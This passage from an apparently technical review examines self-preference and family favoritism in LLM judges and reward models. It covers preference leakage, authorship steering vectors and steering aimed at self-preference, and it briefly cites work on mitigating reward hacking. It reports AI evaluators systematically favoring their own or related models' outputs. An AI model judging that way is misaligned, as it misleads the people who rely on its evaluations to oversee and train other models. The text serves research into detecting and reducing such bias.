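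All three treated judges also showed a sign of overcorrection. They became more accurate when the cue was present, whereas a judge that ignored the cue should be about as accurate with it as without it. Based on its figures, the cue corrected about 60% of the verdicts that Llama-3.1-8B had gotten wrong without it. This is probably because the cue in the stylistic tests is always on the worse answer, as it was in training, so a judge can score well by treating confidence or neat formatting as evidence of an error. Bias sensitivity can't detect this because it counts only verdicts that change from right to wrong.

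The filtering could explain part of the increase, since it kept only rewritten pairs that a strong model judged correctly. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on the same pairs fell slightly, from 83.9% to 81.8%. Placing the cue on the better answer would settle the question. The DPO run on the gold judges' verdicts had a similar flaw, because every correction went against the judge's own summary.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found this kind of overcorrection in reward models already in use. An older model preferred long answers. The developers of several newer models had selected training data to remove that preference, and those models sometimes chose a wrong answer over a correct but wordy one.

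### FairJudge

*FairJudge* comes closer to addressing self-preference, at least in its stated aims, because it lists "model provenance" among the irrelevant cues that distort verdicts, along with position, length and format.

Its training set of about 16,000 examples draws on the records behind JudgeLM, whose verdicts came from GPT-4. The researchers grouped the records by topic, discarded invalid comparisons and raised the share of hard cases from 6.1% to 16.8%. Each example contains a task, reference information, two answers, a grading rubric, the reasoning and a verdict. Some examples vary features that shouldn't matter, including the order of the answers and "teacher model provenance", which probably means which model supplied the judgment, not which model wrote the answers.

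Training starts from Qwen3-VL models of 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters and has three stages. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the judge to apply the rubric. DPO then raises the probability of a stronger judge's verdict relative to a weaker judge's verdict on the same pair. Finally, GRPO rewards pairwise verdicts that match the reference scores and individual scores close to them, to make the judge's verdicts and scores consistent with each other. Removing one stage at a time shows how much each contributed to the largest model's agreement with the reference labels.

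| Version of the 8-billion-parameter judge | PandaLM test (human labels) | JudgeLM test | FairJudge's own test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 69.6% | 73.8% | 66.4% |
| Without supervised fine-tuning | 74.1% | 76.3% | 68.6% |
| Without DPO | 75.7% | 77.6% | 68.2% |
| Without GRPO | 74.5% | 76.8% | 68.9% |
| All three stages | 76.8% | 78.8% | 71.5% |

DPO, the stage meant to remove bias, made the smallest difference on the human labels (1.1 points). It had the largest effect on FairJudge's own test, which comes from the same process as the training data. Agreement between individual scores and pairwise verdicts rose from 60.6% to 65.5%.

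None of these results measures self-preference, or favoritism toward Qwen or GPT-4. The ablations don't measure the effect of any single cue either, so they can't show whether DPO removed bias or made the judge more accurate. Higher agreement with JudgeLM's labels is particularly hard to interpret, because a judge that had learned GPT-4's preferences would also match those labels more often.

### Favoring a model's students

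Family favoritism can also arise from how the evaluated models were trained. If GPT-4o writes the training data for a small model and then judges that model's answers, it may be grading answers that imitate its own. Li, Sun and colleagues tested this in *Preference Leakage* (2025), using GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-flash and Llama-3.3-70B both to generate training data and to judge.

Each teacher answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers and did the same with Qwen-2.5-14B. They started these student models from versions without instruction training, to avoid traces of other teachers. The teachers then judged pairs of students on two sets of requests, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

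If W(A, B) is the share of comparisons that student A wins when teacher B is the judge, the leakage score simplifies to

leakage = ½ · [ (W(A, A) − W(A, B)) / (W(A, A) + W(A, B)) + (W(B, B) − W(B, A)) / (W(B, B) + W(B, A)) ]

Both judges evaluate the same answers, so a better student doesn't raise the score by itself. If each judge gave its own student 62% of the wins and the other student 38%, the score would be 24%.

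| Teachers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama-3.3 and Gemini-1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that judges favor their students in most pairings, but the score can't show which judge is responsible. Without ties, a vote for one student is a vote against the other, so one biased judge can make both halves of the formula positive. GPT-4o and Llama agree about their students, and both disagree with Gemini. Gemini's favoritism toward its own student could explain the whole pattern, but so could a preference shared by GPT-4o and Llama.

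A smaller test with human labels gives firmer evidence about one judge, GPT-4. Li and colleagues selected pairs that included an answer from a related student model, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. The share of cases in which GPT-4 chose the student's answer but people preferred the other was 17.8 points higher than the share with the opposite mistake. Guessing can't explain this difference, because a judge that guessed would make both mistakes equally often. Calibration with extra held-out data reduced the difference to 7.3 points, while a warning in the prompt slightly increased it.

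The effect weakened as the judges became more distantly related to the teachers. With GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-flash as teachers of the Mistral students, average leakage was 23.6% when the same two models were the judges. It was 8.9% with their close relatives GPT-4-turbo and Gemini-1.5-pro as judges, and 2.8% with the older GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini-1.0-pro.

Li and colleagues also tested indirect descent by having the first students write the training data for a new generation of students. Leakage from the original teachers was still 19.3%, or 22.3% when the first students answered different prompts, so a preference can survive an intermediate model. In this test, though, the graded model descends from the judge. The experiment didn't cover evaluators that descend from the model they grade, as trained evaluators often do.

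Leakage also depended on what the student learned from the teacher. It was only 5.2% for students trained through DPO on their teachers' choices between existing answers. This might mean that an evaluator picks up less from a teacher's verdicts than from its prose, but the inference is uncertain because these students wrote answers and did no judging.

The judges did not seem to recognize their students. When asked to identify a student's answer in a pair, they were right 29.8% to 52.0% of the time, no better than guessing. A small classifier trained on the students' answers could tell the three apart with 82.4% accuracy, so the answers did carry traces of their teachers. These results fit the familiarity account better than the recognition account, and mean that an evaluator with no self-recognition could still favor related models.

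### Favoring the starting model

Reward models offer a more direct test of inheritance, because researchers can train several on the same data from different starting points. *RewardBench 2* (2025) does this with models from the Llama, Qwen and Tulu families. The reward models scored eight models' answers to 977 prompts. Because the reward models score on different scales, the comparison uses ranks within each prompt.

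Reward models ranked answers from their own starting model or its family slightly higher than other reward models did. The difference was statistically significant and persisted when the researchers separated the reward models by training data. Training on preferences that included Tulu's answers also strengthened the preference for Tulu.

Tulu 3 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were both trained from the same pretrained Llama model. Reward models built on them still differed in the direction of their preference, so the preference can't come from pretraining alone. G. and Lindsey's finding that a model becomes more confident about its own text during later training would fit this. The comparison can't show which reward models were right, because nobody labeled the quality of the answers.

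Developers have a practical reason to accept such a preference. When the researchers used reward models to train a Tulu model, strong reward models from the Tulu line led to average scores of 59.5 to 60.7 on later tests. Llama-based ones led to scores of 54.5 to 56.4, even though they were better judges on the benchmark. A developer may therefore get better results from an evaluator closely related to the model being trained, although favoritism would be hardest to notice in that case.

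Fein and colleagues measured sensitivity to style in five reward models and got a different picture. For each of ten language models m, they calculated how much more predictable a text was to m than to the others:

relative familiarity = (log-probability per byte under m) − (median of the same figure for the other nine models)

They then correlated this with the rewards for 4,800 answers written by many different models. All five reward models showed their strongest positive correlation, between 0.18 and 0.37, with the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, although none of them had started from it. For the four whose starting models were among the ten, the correlations with the starting model's style were only 0.11, 0.19, 0.06 and −0.05. Llama-based reward models were hardly more sensitive to Llama's style than Qwen-based ones were.

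These correlations don't control for quality. Qwen2.5-7B may assign higher probability to good answers than the other models do, so some of the correlation may reflect sound judgment. Even so, the results suggest that favoritism toward the starting model is small compared with other style preferences, and that an evaluator can favor a model it wasn't trained from. A likely source of such favoritism is the preference data, which often contain answers by a few popular model families.

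Like *RewardBench 2*, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) finds that traces of the starting model survive. Reward models built from different starting models still differed in the values they rewarded after training with identical data and settings. These differences concern the values an answer expresses, not who wrote it, but they show that sharing training data doesn't make evaluators interchangeable.

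Family favoritism is common but not universal among general-purpose judges. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to models of their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges didn't. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), Koyama, Wada and colleagues had 12 multimodal models grade one another's captions. After adjusting for each judge's strictness and each model's caption quality, they found that four Qwen-based models gave one another above-average scores in nine of 12 cases. LLaVA-1.5 favored two of its successors, which reused parts of its design or training material.

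### From injected cues to authorship

An evaluator's resistance to injected cues is weak evidence that it will judge related models' answers fairly. A researcher can add a confident tone to any answer, and that tone looks the same to every judge. But familiarity depends on the judge, since a text that is predictable to one model may be less predictable to another. Zhou and colleagues' training doesn't reward an evaluator for ignoring how predictable a text is to it, and their test wouldn't detect a failure to do so.

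The two problems overlap. Li and colleagues had Qwen-3-8B rewrite the students' answers to remove one kind of surface feature at a time. In the GPT and Gemini pairing, removing style reduced leakage from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing format reduced it to 9.8%. In the Llama and Gemini pairing, the same changes reduced it only from 18.8% to about 14.5%. An evaluator that ignored formatting and tone might therefore show less family favoritism, but much of it would remain in both pairings. Fein and colleagues found that removing a single direction from a reward model's activations usually reduces length bias, but doesn't reduce sensitivity to a model's style.

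Training against one cue doesn't reliably protect against another, even when both are easy to describe. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a separate model trained to detect four biases: position, length, majority opinion and emotional tone. This detector critiqued the verdicts of three judges, which then reconsidered them. For three biases the detector wasn't trained on, the judges' accuracy fell in five of nine cases. The losses were at most 2.6 points, and accuracy rose by up to 10.8 points when the misleading cue was a fabricated citation, so the average effect was slightly positive. But the detector also made all three judges less consistent when the order of the answers changed, even though it was trained to detect position bias.

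Cue training could even introduce an authorship bias. In Zhou and colleagues' training data, GPT-4o wrote the extra answers with stylistic cues, and all of them were labeled "rejected". An evaluator could therefore lower its loss by learning to penalize GPT-4o's style, regardless of the cue. Their benchmark wouldn't reveal this bias, because Gemini rewrote both answers in its stylistic pairs.

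## Steering a model's sense of authorship

Fine-tuning a judge and building a dedicated evaluator both involve training a model, while steering only changes the judge's activations as it runs. If self-preference is caused by a model recognizing its own text, a vector that makes Llama deny writing its own summary should also stop it from favoring that summary. Researchers have found a vector that controls a model's answers about authorship, but they haven't shown that it affects how the model rates a text's quality.

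### How to build a steering vector

The usual method is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which comes from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. (This is Nina Panickssery; Arjun Panickssery led the fine-tuning experiments on self-recognition.) They used multiple-choice questions in which one answer showed a certain behavior, such as flattering the user, and the other showed its opposite. They ran the model on each question twice, once with each answer letter attached, and recorded the residual stream at that letter. The steering vector for a layer is the average difference:

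v = (1/n) · Σ [h(question, answer with the behavior) − h(question, opposite answer)]

The two prompts in a pair differ only in the final letter, so whatever the question contributes to the activations mostly cancels out.

A toy residual stream with three numbers shows the steps. Suppose a model reads two texts of its own and two by people, with these activations:

| | One text | Another text | Mean |
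|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | (2, 3, 5) | (4, 3, 1) | (3, 3, 3) |
| Written by people | (1, −2, 4) | (−1, 0, 2) | (0, −1, 3) |

Subtracting the means gives (3, 4, 0). The third number might reflect the topic, which varies from text to text but averages out. Dividing the difference by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1. With every vector normalized this way, a given multiplier α scales them all to the same length.

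Now suppose the second number only reflects which word the model is about to print, "Me" or "Someone". Most of the vector would then concern the word and not the author. If n = (0, 1, 0) is the direction for the word, one can remove it by subtracting the vector's projection onto n:

v − (v·n)·n = (0.6, 0.8, 0) − 0.8·(0, 1, 0) = (0.6, 0, 0)

Rescaled to length 1, this is v = (1, 0, 0). If a new text produces h = (−1, 2, 1), steering with α = 4 changes it to

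h′ = h + α·v = (3, 2, 1)

and α = −4 changes it to (−5, 2, 1). A related operation, zeroing out, removes whatever the activations already contain along v. It computes h − (h·v)·v, which here is (0, 2, 1).

A real residual stream has thousands of numbers, and a concept rarely corresponds to one of them. Researchers have to find the right layer by trial. In Llama 2, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues found the largest effects at layer 13 of the 7-billion-parameter model and usually at layer 14 or 15 of the 13-billion-parameter model. The method worked better for some behaviors than others. In the larger model, steering with α = 1 raised the average probability of answers that accept correction from 0.57 to 0.83, but the flattery vector slightly lowered the probability of flattering answers, from 0.63 to 0.60. Large multipliers made the model's writing worse.

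Steering also adds the same amount regardless of how much of the behavior is already present, a limitation that *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) emphasizes. In the toy example, a text whose first number starts at 3 ends up at 7. Steering strong enough to correct one verdict may therefore be far too strong for another.

### The authorship vector

In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct* (2024, published at ICLR 2025), Ackerman and Panickssery applied this approach to authorship. They first tested whether the model could recognize its own writing by showing it one text at a time, with the instructions for writing it, and asking whether it was the author. They counted a comparison as correct if the model gave "Yes" a higher probability for its own text than for the human-written one. This measure is lenient because a model that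 answered "Yes" to every text could still score well if it was more confident about its own.

| Type of text | Chat model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| News highlights (CNN/DailyMail) | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| One-sentence news summaries (XSUM) | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Summaries and extracts from Wikipedia (Dolly) | 52.3% | 49.5% |
| Continuations of human texts (SAD) | 65.8% | 48.5% |

The chat model did better than chance on every dataset except Dolly. The base model, which had not been trained to act as an assistant, was at chance on all four. Ackerman and Panickssery infer that the chat model learned its own style during that training.

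Despite the modest scores, a model's activations contain information about authorship that its answers don't use. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) trained a linear classifier on the activations of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. Given one of the model's news summaries and one by a person, the classifier scored the model's own higher more than 99.9% of the time. However, it was trained on thousands of labeled examples and may have learned to detect machine-written text in general.

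The model's answers also depended little on how predictable the text was. In the continuation dataset, the model's own text was more predictable to it than the human text in 99% of pairs, so choosing the more predictable text would almost always have been right. Yet the correlation between predictability and the model's answers was never more than 0.16, and against human text it was close to zero. A vector built from these answers is therefore unlikely to capture familiarity. If judges favor familiar text, subtracting this vector could leave their preference intact.

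To build the vector, Ackerman and Panickssery selected 734 pairs of texts, one by the model and one by a person, that the model had classified correctly with high confidence. They then asked the model about each text again with two answer options, such as "I wrote it" and "Another author wrote it", and varied which option was A. The model got about 68% of these questions right. They kept the 290 pairs in which it got both texts right, recorded its activations at the last ten tokens of the prompt, and took the difference between the means.

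They also removed a "nuisance" direction, as in the toy example. To find it, they had the model simply print "A" or "B", "Yes" or "No", and words such as "I" and "Someone", and measured how the activations differed.

Keeping only correct answers makes it unclear whether the resulting vector represents how the model perceives the text, the answer it is about to give, or both. In every pair, the model had either read its own text and was about to claim it, or read a human text and was about to deny it.

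Building the vector from human texts is also a problem for judging, since a judge usually compares its own text with another model's. Once Ackerman and Panickssery had made all texts the same length, Llama could hardly tell its own texts from other chat models'. The texts that activated the vector most strongly were cheerful and conversational, while those at the opposite extreme were unpleasant or technical. The vector may therefore represent something closer to "a chatbot wrote this" than to "I wrote this". In the tram example, both summaries came from chatbots, so the vector might not distinguish them well.

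Still, adding the vector at layers 14 to 16 of the model's 32, with multipliers from 3 to 6, made the model claim authorship of every test text. Subtracting it made the model deny writing any of them. Shown a news report about election lawsuits, the untreated model guessed that a journalist had written it, while the steered model answered, "I think that I wrote this!" Applying the vector at later layers had much less effect, probably because earlier layers had already determined the decision and the later ones were converting it into an answer.

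Zeroing out the vector at layer 16 tested whether the model normally relies on it. The probability that the model claimed to have written a text fell from about 50% to under 30%, whoever had written it. The model seems to use the vector when it claims authorship, but removing the vector made it deny authorship more often rather than leaving it undecided.

### Changing the answer or the reading

In those tests, the researchers changed the activations from which the model produces its answer. That can make the model output "I wrote it" without changing how it processed the text. But a judge choosing the better of two summaries outputs only "1" or "2", and a general push toward claiming authorship favors neither. To affect the verdict, steering has to tie the impression of authorship to one of the summaries.

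Ackerman and Panickssery used a technique they call coloring, in which they added a steering vector to every token of the text under evaluation but not at the answer position. When the model read one text at a time, positive coloring made it more likely to say it had written the text, and negative coloring made it less likely. When the model had to choose which of two texts it had written, coloring could also change its choice.

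This bears more directly on judging because the pair is already in the format a judge sees. A researcher would only need to change the question from "which did you write?" to "which is better?". In the equation used earlier to separate the two accounts of self-preference,

log-odds of picking its own text = δ + c·R + k·F

negative coloring of the judge's own text should lower R, the strength of recognition. Suppose it lowers the log-odds of claiming the text by 2 and the log-odds of preferring it by 0.5. The coefficient c would then be 0.25. If the preference didn't move at all, c would be zero. (Both conclusions assume that coloring doesn't change the text's apparent quality, δ, or its familiarity, F.)

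Coloring a text with the vector can make the model misjudge whether it wrote the text, but the vector contributes little to how the model normally recognizes its own writing. In the continuation dataset, how strongly a text activated the vector had a correlation of only 0.11 to 0.13 with how confidently the model claimed or denied authorship, so the vector accounts for less than 2% of the variation. Zeroing it out of the texts lowered the model's confidence in the right answer in 53% to 58% of trials, where 50% would mean no effect. Removing the vector from a judge's own summary would therefore leave the judge mostly able to recognize it. To make the judge deny writing the summary, a developer would have to go beyond removing the vector and steer in the opposite direction, which risks making the judge underrate the summary.

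Later work on a larger model makes the effect of coloring look less general. G. steered Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with a different vector, which tracked the entropy of the model's next-token predictions. Before steering, the model gave "Me" an average probability of 0.85 on 20 of its own summaries and 0.16 on 20 written by people. Steering only the tokens before a summary raised the average for human summaries to 0.71. Steering only the summary's tokens never made the model claim a human summary, and strong steering in either direction lowered the probability for the model's own summaries to about 0.06.

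The two studies used different vectors, so their results don't contradict each other. But if steering in opposite directions makes a model deny writing its own text, the cause may be that steering made the activations abnormal. A test of negative coloring therefore needs a control with random vectors of the same length. Ackerman and Panickssery's positive coloring is less open to this objection, because distorting the activations for a human text wouldn't make the text look more like the model's own.

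### How specific the vector is

The authorship vector could also work by making the model more agreeable, since the model often claims a text by answering yes. To check this, Ackerman and Panickssery steered the model while it answered an unrelated yes-or-no question about recognizing people's names. At layer 16, positive steering had no effect. Negative steering had a modest effect when the multiplier was high enough. Results were similar on a second unrelated task, and zeroing out the vector did not affect the results of either task.

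One proposal is that the direction runs from "self" to "not self", so its negative end overlaps with negation in general. For example, when asked in an informal test whether the abbreviation for Maine was "Me" or "Mn", the model chose "Mn" under strong negative steering, as if the steering suppressed the word "me" even where it had nothing to do with authorship.

This asymmetry is a problem because reducing self-preference requires steering in the negative direction, which is less specific. If a judge is checking whether its own text meets a requirement, negative steering might make it say "no" more often for reasons unrelated to authorship, and the result would look like a reduction in bias. Comparing two texts avoids yes-or-no answers, but positive steering could still pull the model toward the letter A, even after the researchers had removed the nuisance direction. When asked for the Roman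 numeral for one, the steered model chose option A, "V", over option B, "I".

The vector also seems to represent something like approval. When Ackerman and Panickssery set the multiplier too high, the model produced nonsense in which it repeated that it was "good", and they concluded that "good" was probably part of what the vector represents. St. Amand and colleagues similarly found that models tend to claim they wrote text they rate highly. This link between approval and authorship would seriously confound a test of judging, because subtracting the vector from a summary might lower the judge's rating by making the summary seem worse rather than making it seem like someone else's.

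### The missing test

Ackerman and Panickssery measured claims of authorship, not judgments of quality. It is therefore still unknown whether making a judge deny writing its own text lowers its self-preference, and no later study seems to have tested this directly. Barzdukas and colleagues extended the work to self-preference but built their vectors from biased verdicts. *Manipulating Self Preference in LLMs*, an earlier post on the same project by Nguyen, Barzdukas and colleagues, listed the link between recognition and preference as a question for later. St. Amand and colleagues cite the authorship vector, but they changed recognition by fine-tuning and didn't examine activations.

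Experiments with authorship labels suggest how much steering might change scores. Chae and colleagues matched story selections for quality and found that judges gave them about 4.9 out of 7 when they were labeled as the judge's own and about 4.5 when they were labeled as another model's. Compared with unlabeled scores, "your own" raised the average and "another language model" lowered it. A steering vector that produced the same beliefs as these labels could change scores by a similar amount. It could also overcorrect by convincing the judge that someone else wrote the text, since the fair baseline is a judge with no belief about authorship.

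Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) steered quality scores directly in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, the closest study in method. They took answers with and without a misleading cue, such as "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:" at the beginning, and built vectors from cases in which the cue clearly changed the judge's score. Across seven kinds of cue, adding the vector to the judge's activations reproduced the biased scores on answers without the cue, and subtracting it restored the original scores on answers with the cue. Random vectors of the same length moved scores only about a tenth as much.

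This shows that steering can change how a judge rates a text, and that it can target a cue about the text's source. But the label "GPT-4:" is a cue about a model's reputation. The steered judges were Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, so the label never marked an answer as the judge's own.

A direct test could combine the two methods. It would need a judge that can tell its own text from another model's, which makes Llama3-8B-Instruct a poor choice. The researchers would build the authorship vector from the judge's texts and other models' texts, then remove a quality direction built from good and bad texts that the judge didn't write. They would subtract the result from the judge's activations on its own answer, check that the judge no longer identifies the answer as its own, and ask it which answer is better. The better answer in each pair would need to be known, and in some pairs it would have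 to be the judge's own, to show whether steering makes the judge fairer or just less favorable to its own answers.

If the judge denied writing its own answers but its verdicts stayed the same, that would be strong evidence that its stated belief about authorship doesn't cause the bias. Recognition could still play a part, because the separate signal that G. and Lindsey found, a model's greater confidence when it reads its own output, could influence the verdict.

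## Steering vectors aimed at self-preference

A steering vector can also target the verdict directly. Researchers compare the judge's activations when it picks its own text with its activations when it picks the other one, instead of comparing texts by different authors. *Breaking the Mirror* reports two attempts at this, both with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The best vectors overturned 97% of the illegitimate verdicts, but also many verdicts that the gold judges had agreed with.

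### The first attempt

In the first version, described in a blog post, Llama compared its own summaries of 1,000 news articles with summaries by other authors. The team kept only pairs on which Llama gave the same verdict in both orders with high confidence. Llama preferred its own summary to GPT-3.5's summary 77.5% of the time. The team had no gold judges yet, so it used MMLU scores to argue that this was too often. Llama scored slightly lower than GPT-3.5 on MMLU, but MMLU is a multiple-choice exam and doesn't test summarizing.

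They recorded the residual stream at all 32 layers for each of the last ten prompt tokens, which gave 320 candidate vectors. Each vector was the average activation when Llama picked its own summary minus the average when it picked the other one. As in the work on authorship, they removed a nuisance direction for the printed words and scaled every vector to length 1. Adding such a vector should increase self-preference, and subtracting the vector should reduce it.

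Only four of the 320 vectors looked promising. Those from layers 14, 15 and 16 increased self-preference when added but didn't reduce it when subtracted. The layer 12 vector did both, though very unevenly. At a strength of 18, adding it turned about 85% of Llama's verdicts for GPT-3.5 into verdicts for Llama itself, while subtracting it removed only about 26% of the verdicts the team considered biased.

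So the vector was good at creating self-preference but poor at removing it. Even the 26% is hard to interpret, because it could include good choices that steering overturned, and there was no reference verdict for each pair to check against. The team also picked the layer and strength by trying several hundred combinations on Llama's verdicts, and the best of that many will usually look better than it would on new articles.

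### The data and the two prompts

*Breaking the Mirror* started from 1,000 XSUM articles and added reference verdicts from the three gold judges. The team discarded pairs where the order of the summaries affected the verdicts of either Llama or the gold judges.

This filter probably removed most of the data. Barzdukas and colleagues report that people checked all 283 annotated decisions. If that is the whole set, the results cover 28% of the articles, and most of the missing ones are those where a judge had no clear preference or was strongly influenced by position. A judge in actual use has to judge those pairs too.

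Llama judged the summaries under two prompts. The unaware prompt calls them "Summary1" and "Summary2" and asks for "1" or "2". The aware prompt labels one as Llama's and the other as another model's, and asks for "Mine" or "Other". It also tells Llama, twice, to consider its own writing preferences. That is close to an instruction to be biased, so a difference between the two prompts can't be attributed to the labels alone.

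The labels probably also matter, as they did in Chae and colleagues' story-element test. A vector built under the aware prompt could therefore encode Llama's response to a label and have little effect on unlabeled text.

### Building the vector from verdicts

The first method was CAA, with the contrast set up so that adding the vector should reduce bias:

v = (average activation for unbiased verdicts) − (average activation for biased verdicts)

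The two groups here contain different articles and different summaries, unlike the matched prompts in the original use of CAA. The vector therefore includes any average difference between the groups, such as the difficulty of the pairs.

It also matters which verdicts count as unbiased. The natural reading is that they are the unbiased agreements, in which Llama and the gold judges both chose GPT-3.5's summary. The groups then compare as follows:

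| Group | Llama picks | Gold judges prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased agreement (added) | GPT-3.5's summary | GPT-3.5's summary |
| Illegitimate self-preference (subtracted) | its own | GPT-3.5's summary |
| Legitimate self-preference (not used) | its own | its own |

The gold judges' preference is the same in the first two groups, so it cancels, leaving only the difference between picking GPT-3.5's summary and picking Llama's own. Such a vector pushes Llama away from its own summaries whether or not they are better.

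### The optimized vector

The second method learns the vector by gradient descent, in the same way that training learns a model's weights. The weights stay frozen, and the only numbers that change are those in the added vector, h. For a prompt X with a desired answer Y⁺ and an undesired answer Y⁻, the loss is

loss = −log P(Y⁺ | X; h) − log(1 − P(Y⁻ | X; h))

P(Y | X; h) is the probability that the model gives answer Y while h is added to its activations. The first term is large when the desired answer is unlikely, and the second is large when the undesired answer is likely. For the tram article, Y⁺ is the answer that picks GPT-3.5's summary and Y⁻ is the one that picks Llama's.

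When the judge can only answer "1" or "2", the two terms are nearly equal. If the desired answer has probability p, the undesired one has probability of about 1 − p, so the loss is about −2·log p. This is 4.61 when p is 0.1, 1.39 when p is 0.5 and 0.21 when p is 0.9. The two terms differ noticeably only when the model can respond in other ways, such as with the explanations that the aware prompt allows.

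Barzdukas and colleagues trained this vector on the 20% of illegitimate cases in which Llama was most likely to pick its own summary. That is only 6 to 12 pairs, given an estimated 31 to 62 illegitimate cases in all. They present the small training set as an advantage because labeled examples of bias are scarce. They ran 20 steps at layer 14 and report that layers 14 to 16 worked best.

Every training example trained the vector to make Llama pick the other summary. The loss does not penalize rejecting a better summary by Llama or changing a verdict that was already right. Adding examples where Llama is right to prefer its own summary, with that summary as the desired answer, would at least make the loss favor a more selective vector.

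*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) describes a later variant of the method that stops training on an example once its loss falls to a set target and resumes if the loss rises again. This prevents the optimizer from lowering the loss on some examples so far that the model's output becomes incoherent while other examples are still above the target.

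### The flip rates

The results are flip rates for three groups of verdicts, all at a steering multiplier of 0.1. The last row shows the results for a prompt that warned the judge about self-preference.

| Intervention | Illegitimate self-preference | Unbiased agreement | Legitimate self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA vector, unaware prompt | 97% | 23% | 87% |
| Optimized vector, unaware prompt | 97% | 50% | 47% |
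| CAA vector, aware prompt | 97% | 20% | 93% |
| Optimized vector, aware prompt | 23% | 83% | 78% |
| Warning in the prompt | 0% | 88% | 100% |

In the first column, a flip moves Llama from its own summary to the one the gold judges preferred, so a higher number is better. In the second, Llama and the gold judges had both chosen GPT-3.5's summary, so a flip moves Llama to its own, worse summary. In the third, both had chosen Llama's summary, and a flip makes Llama reject it. An ideal intervention would score 100%, 0% and 0%.

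The 97% applies only to the first column. With 31 to 62 cases, it means all but one or two verdicts changed. The DPO-trained judge changed about half of these verdicts but only about a tenth of those in the other two groups, where every vector changed more.

Barzdukas and colleagues give an example from each group for the CAA vector under the aware prompt. Llama switches to GPT-3.5's summary of the tram article and still chooses GPT-3.5's summary of the Gromit article. It correctly keeps its own summary of the dinosaur article, but this example is not typical, since the same vector overturned 93% of the legitimate verdicts at the strength used in the table.

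They also report that steering moved Llama's average probability of picking its own summary toward the share of pairs in which the gold judges preferred that summary. This result is weaker than it may appear, because a judge can pick its own summary at the right overall rate and still pick it in the wrong pairs.

### Why the legitimate verdicts flip too

A fixed vector has much the same problem as a fixed handicap in a race. Suppose steering lowers the log-odds of Llama picking its own summary by s:

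ℓ′ = ℓ − s

Llama's verdict for its own summary flips whenever ℓ is smaller than s. With s = 3, a verdict that Llama gave with a probability of 0.9 (ℓ = 2.20) flips, but one with a probability of 0.98 (ℓ = 3.89) doesn't. Whether the summary deserved to win has no effect, so the vector can preserve legitimate verdicts only to the extent that Llama was more confident in them than in undeserved ones.

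The CAA vectors behave roughly as if they shifted every verdict by the same amount. They overturned nearly all the verdicts that favored Llama's own summaries, whether right or wrong, and left most of the others unchanged. Steering doesn't have to shift verdicts equally, since the later layers process the vector together with the text.

The CAA vectors still turned 20% to 23% of the unbiased agreements from verdicts for GPT-3.5 into verdicts for Llama, which a pure push away from Llama's summaries would never do. After steering under the unaware prompt, Llama picked its own summary more often in this group, where that summary was worse (23% of pairs), than in the group where it had been the legitimate choice (13%).

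Under the unaware prompt, the optimized vector fixed the group it was trained to fix, but Llama's verdicts on the other two groups no longer had much to do with which summary was better. Llama picked its own summary in 50% of the former agreements and 53% of the legitimate cases.

### A possible position effect

A steering vector can also change a verdict without changing how the judge evaluates the texts. In the three printed examples, Llama's summary always comes first. If most of the test pairs had that order, a vector that made "2" more likely would overturn verdicts for Llama's summaries and preserve verdicts for GPT-3.5's, as the CAA vectors did. Under the aware prompt, a vector that made the word "Other" more likely would have the same effect whichever summary came first.

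The first attempt removed a nuisance direction to guard against some effects of this kind, but the CAA formula in *Breaking the Mirror* has no such step. Barzdukas and colleagues say order bias remains a major confounder for CAA even after their filtering, and suggest that future work have the judge score summaries individually.

A simpler check for the unaware prompt would be to steer each pair in both orders and count a flip only if Llama switches to the other summary both times. A vector that favors "2" would fail in the order that puts Llama's own summary second.

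### The strange prompt baseline

The prompt included a warning that evaluators tend to prefer their own outputs, partly because of lower perplexity, and an instruction for Llama to still choose its own response if that response was objectively better. If Llama's results are read as flip rates, it disagreed with the gold judges almost every time, so a scoring error seems likely.

The row makes more sense if its last two numbers are the shares of verdicts that stayed the same. Barzdukas and colleagues define stability as the share of correct votes that the judge preserves, although the table's caption describes flip rates. On that reading, the warning changed no verdicts for Llama's own summaries and changed 12% of the agreements, as one would expect from a weak prompt.

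The optimized vector under the aware prompt may have the same problem. If its numbers are all flip rates, the judge got most verdicts wrong in all three groups. If the last two are shares preserved, the vector changed 23%, 17% and 22% of the verdicts, so its effect was weak. The CAA rows are less doubtful, because Barzdukas and colleagues discuss in the text CAA's high flip rate on legitimate cases.

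Either way, the warning is a weak baseline. Steering would have to beat a stronger one, such as the structured prompt from Yang and colleagues, to justify needing access to the model's internals.

### What the human check does to the 97%

People agreed with the gold judges on 90.5% of the unbiased agreements and 84.7% of the cases of legitimate self-preference, but on only 43.8% of the illegitimate cases. The headline result therefore depends on the least reliable labels.

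Disagreement between Llama and the gold judges is what puts a pair in the illegitimate group, and the gold judges' own mistakes are bound to collect there. If the gold judges are right with probability g and Llama with probability a, and their errors are independent, then

P(gold judges right | they disagree with Llama) = g·(1 − a) / [g·(1 − a) + (1 − g)·a]

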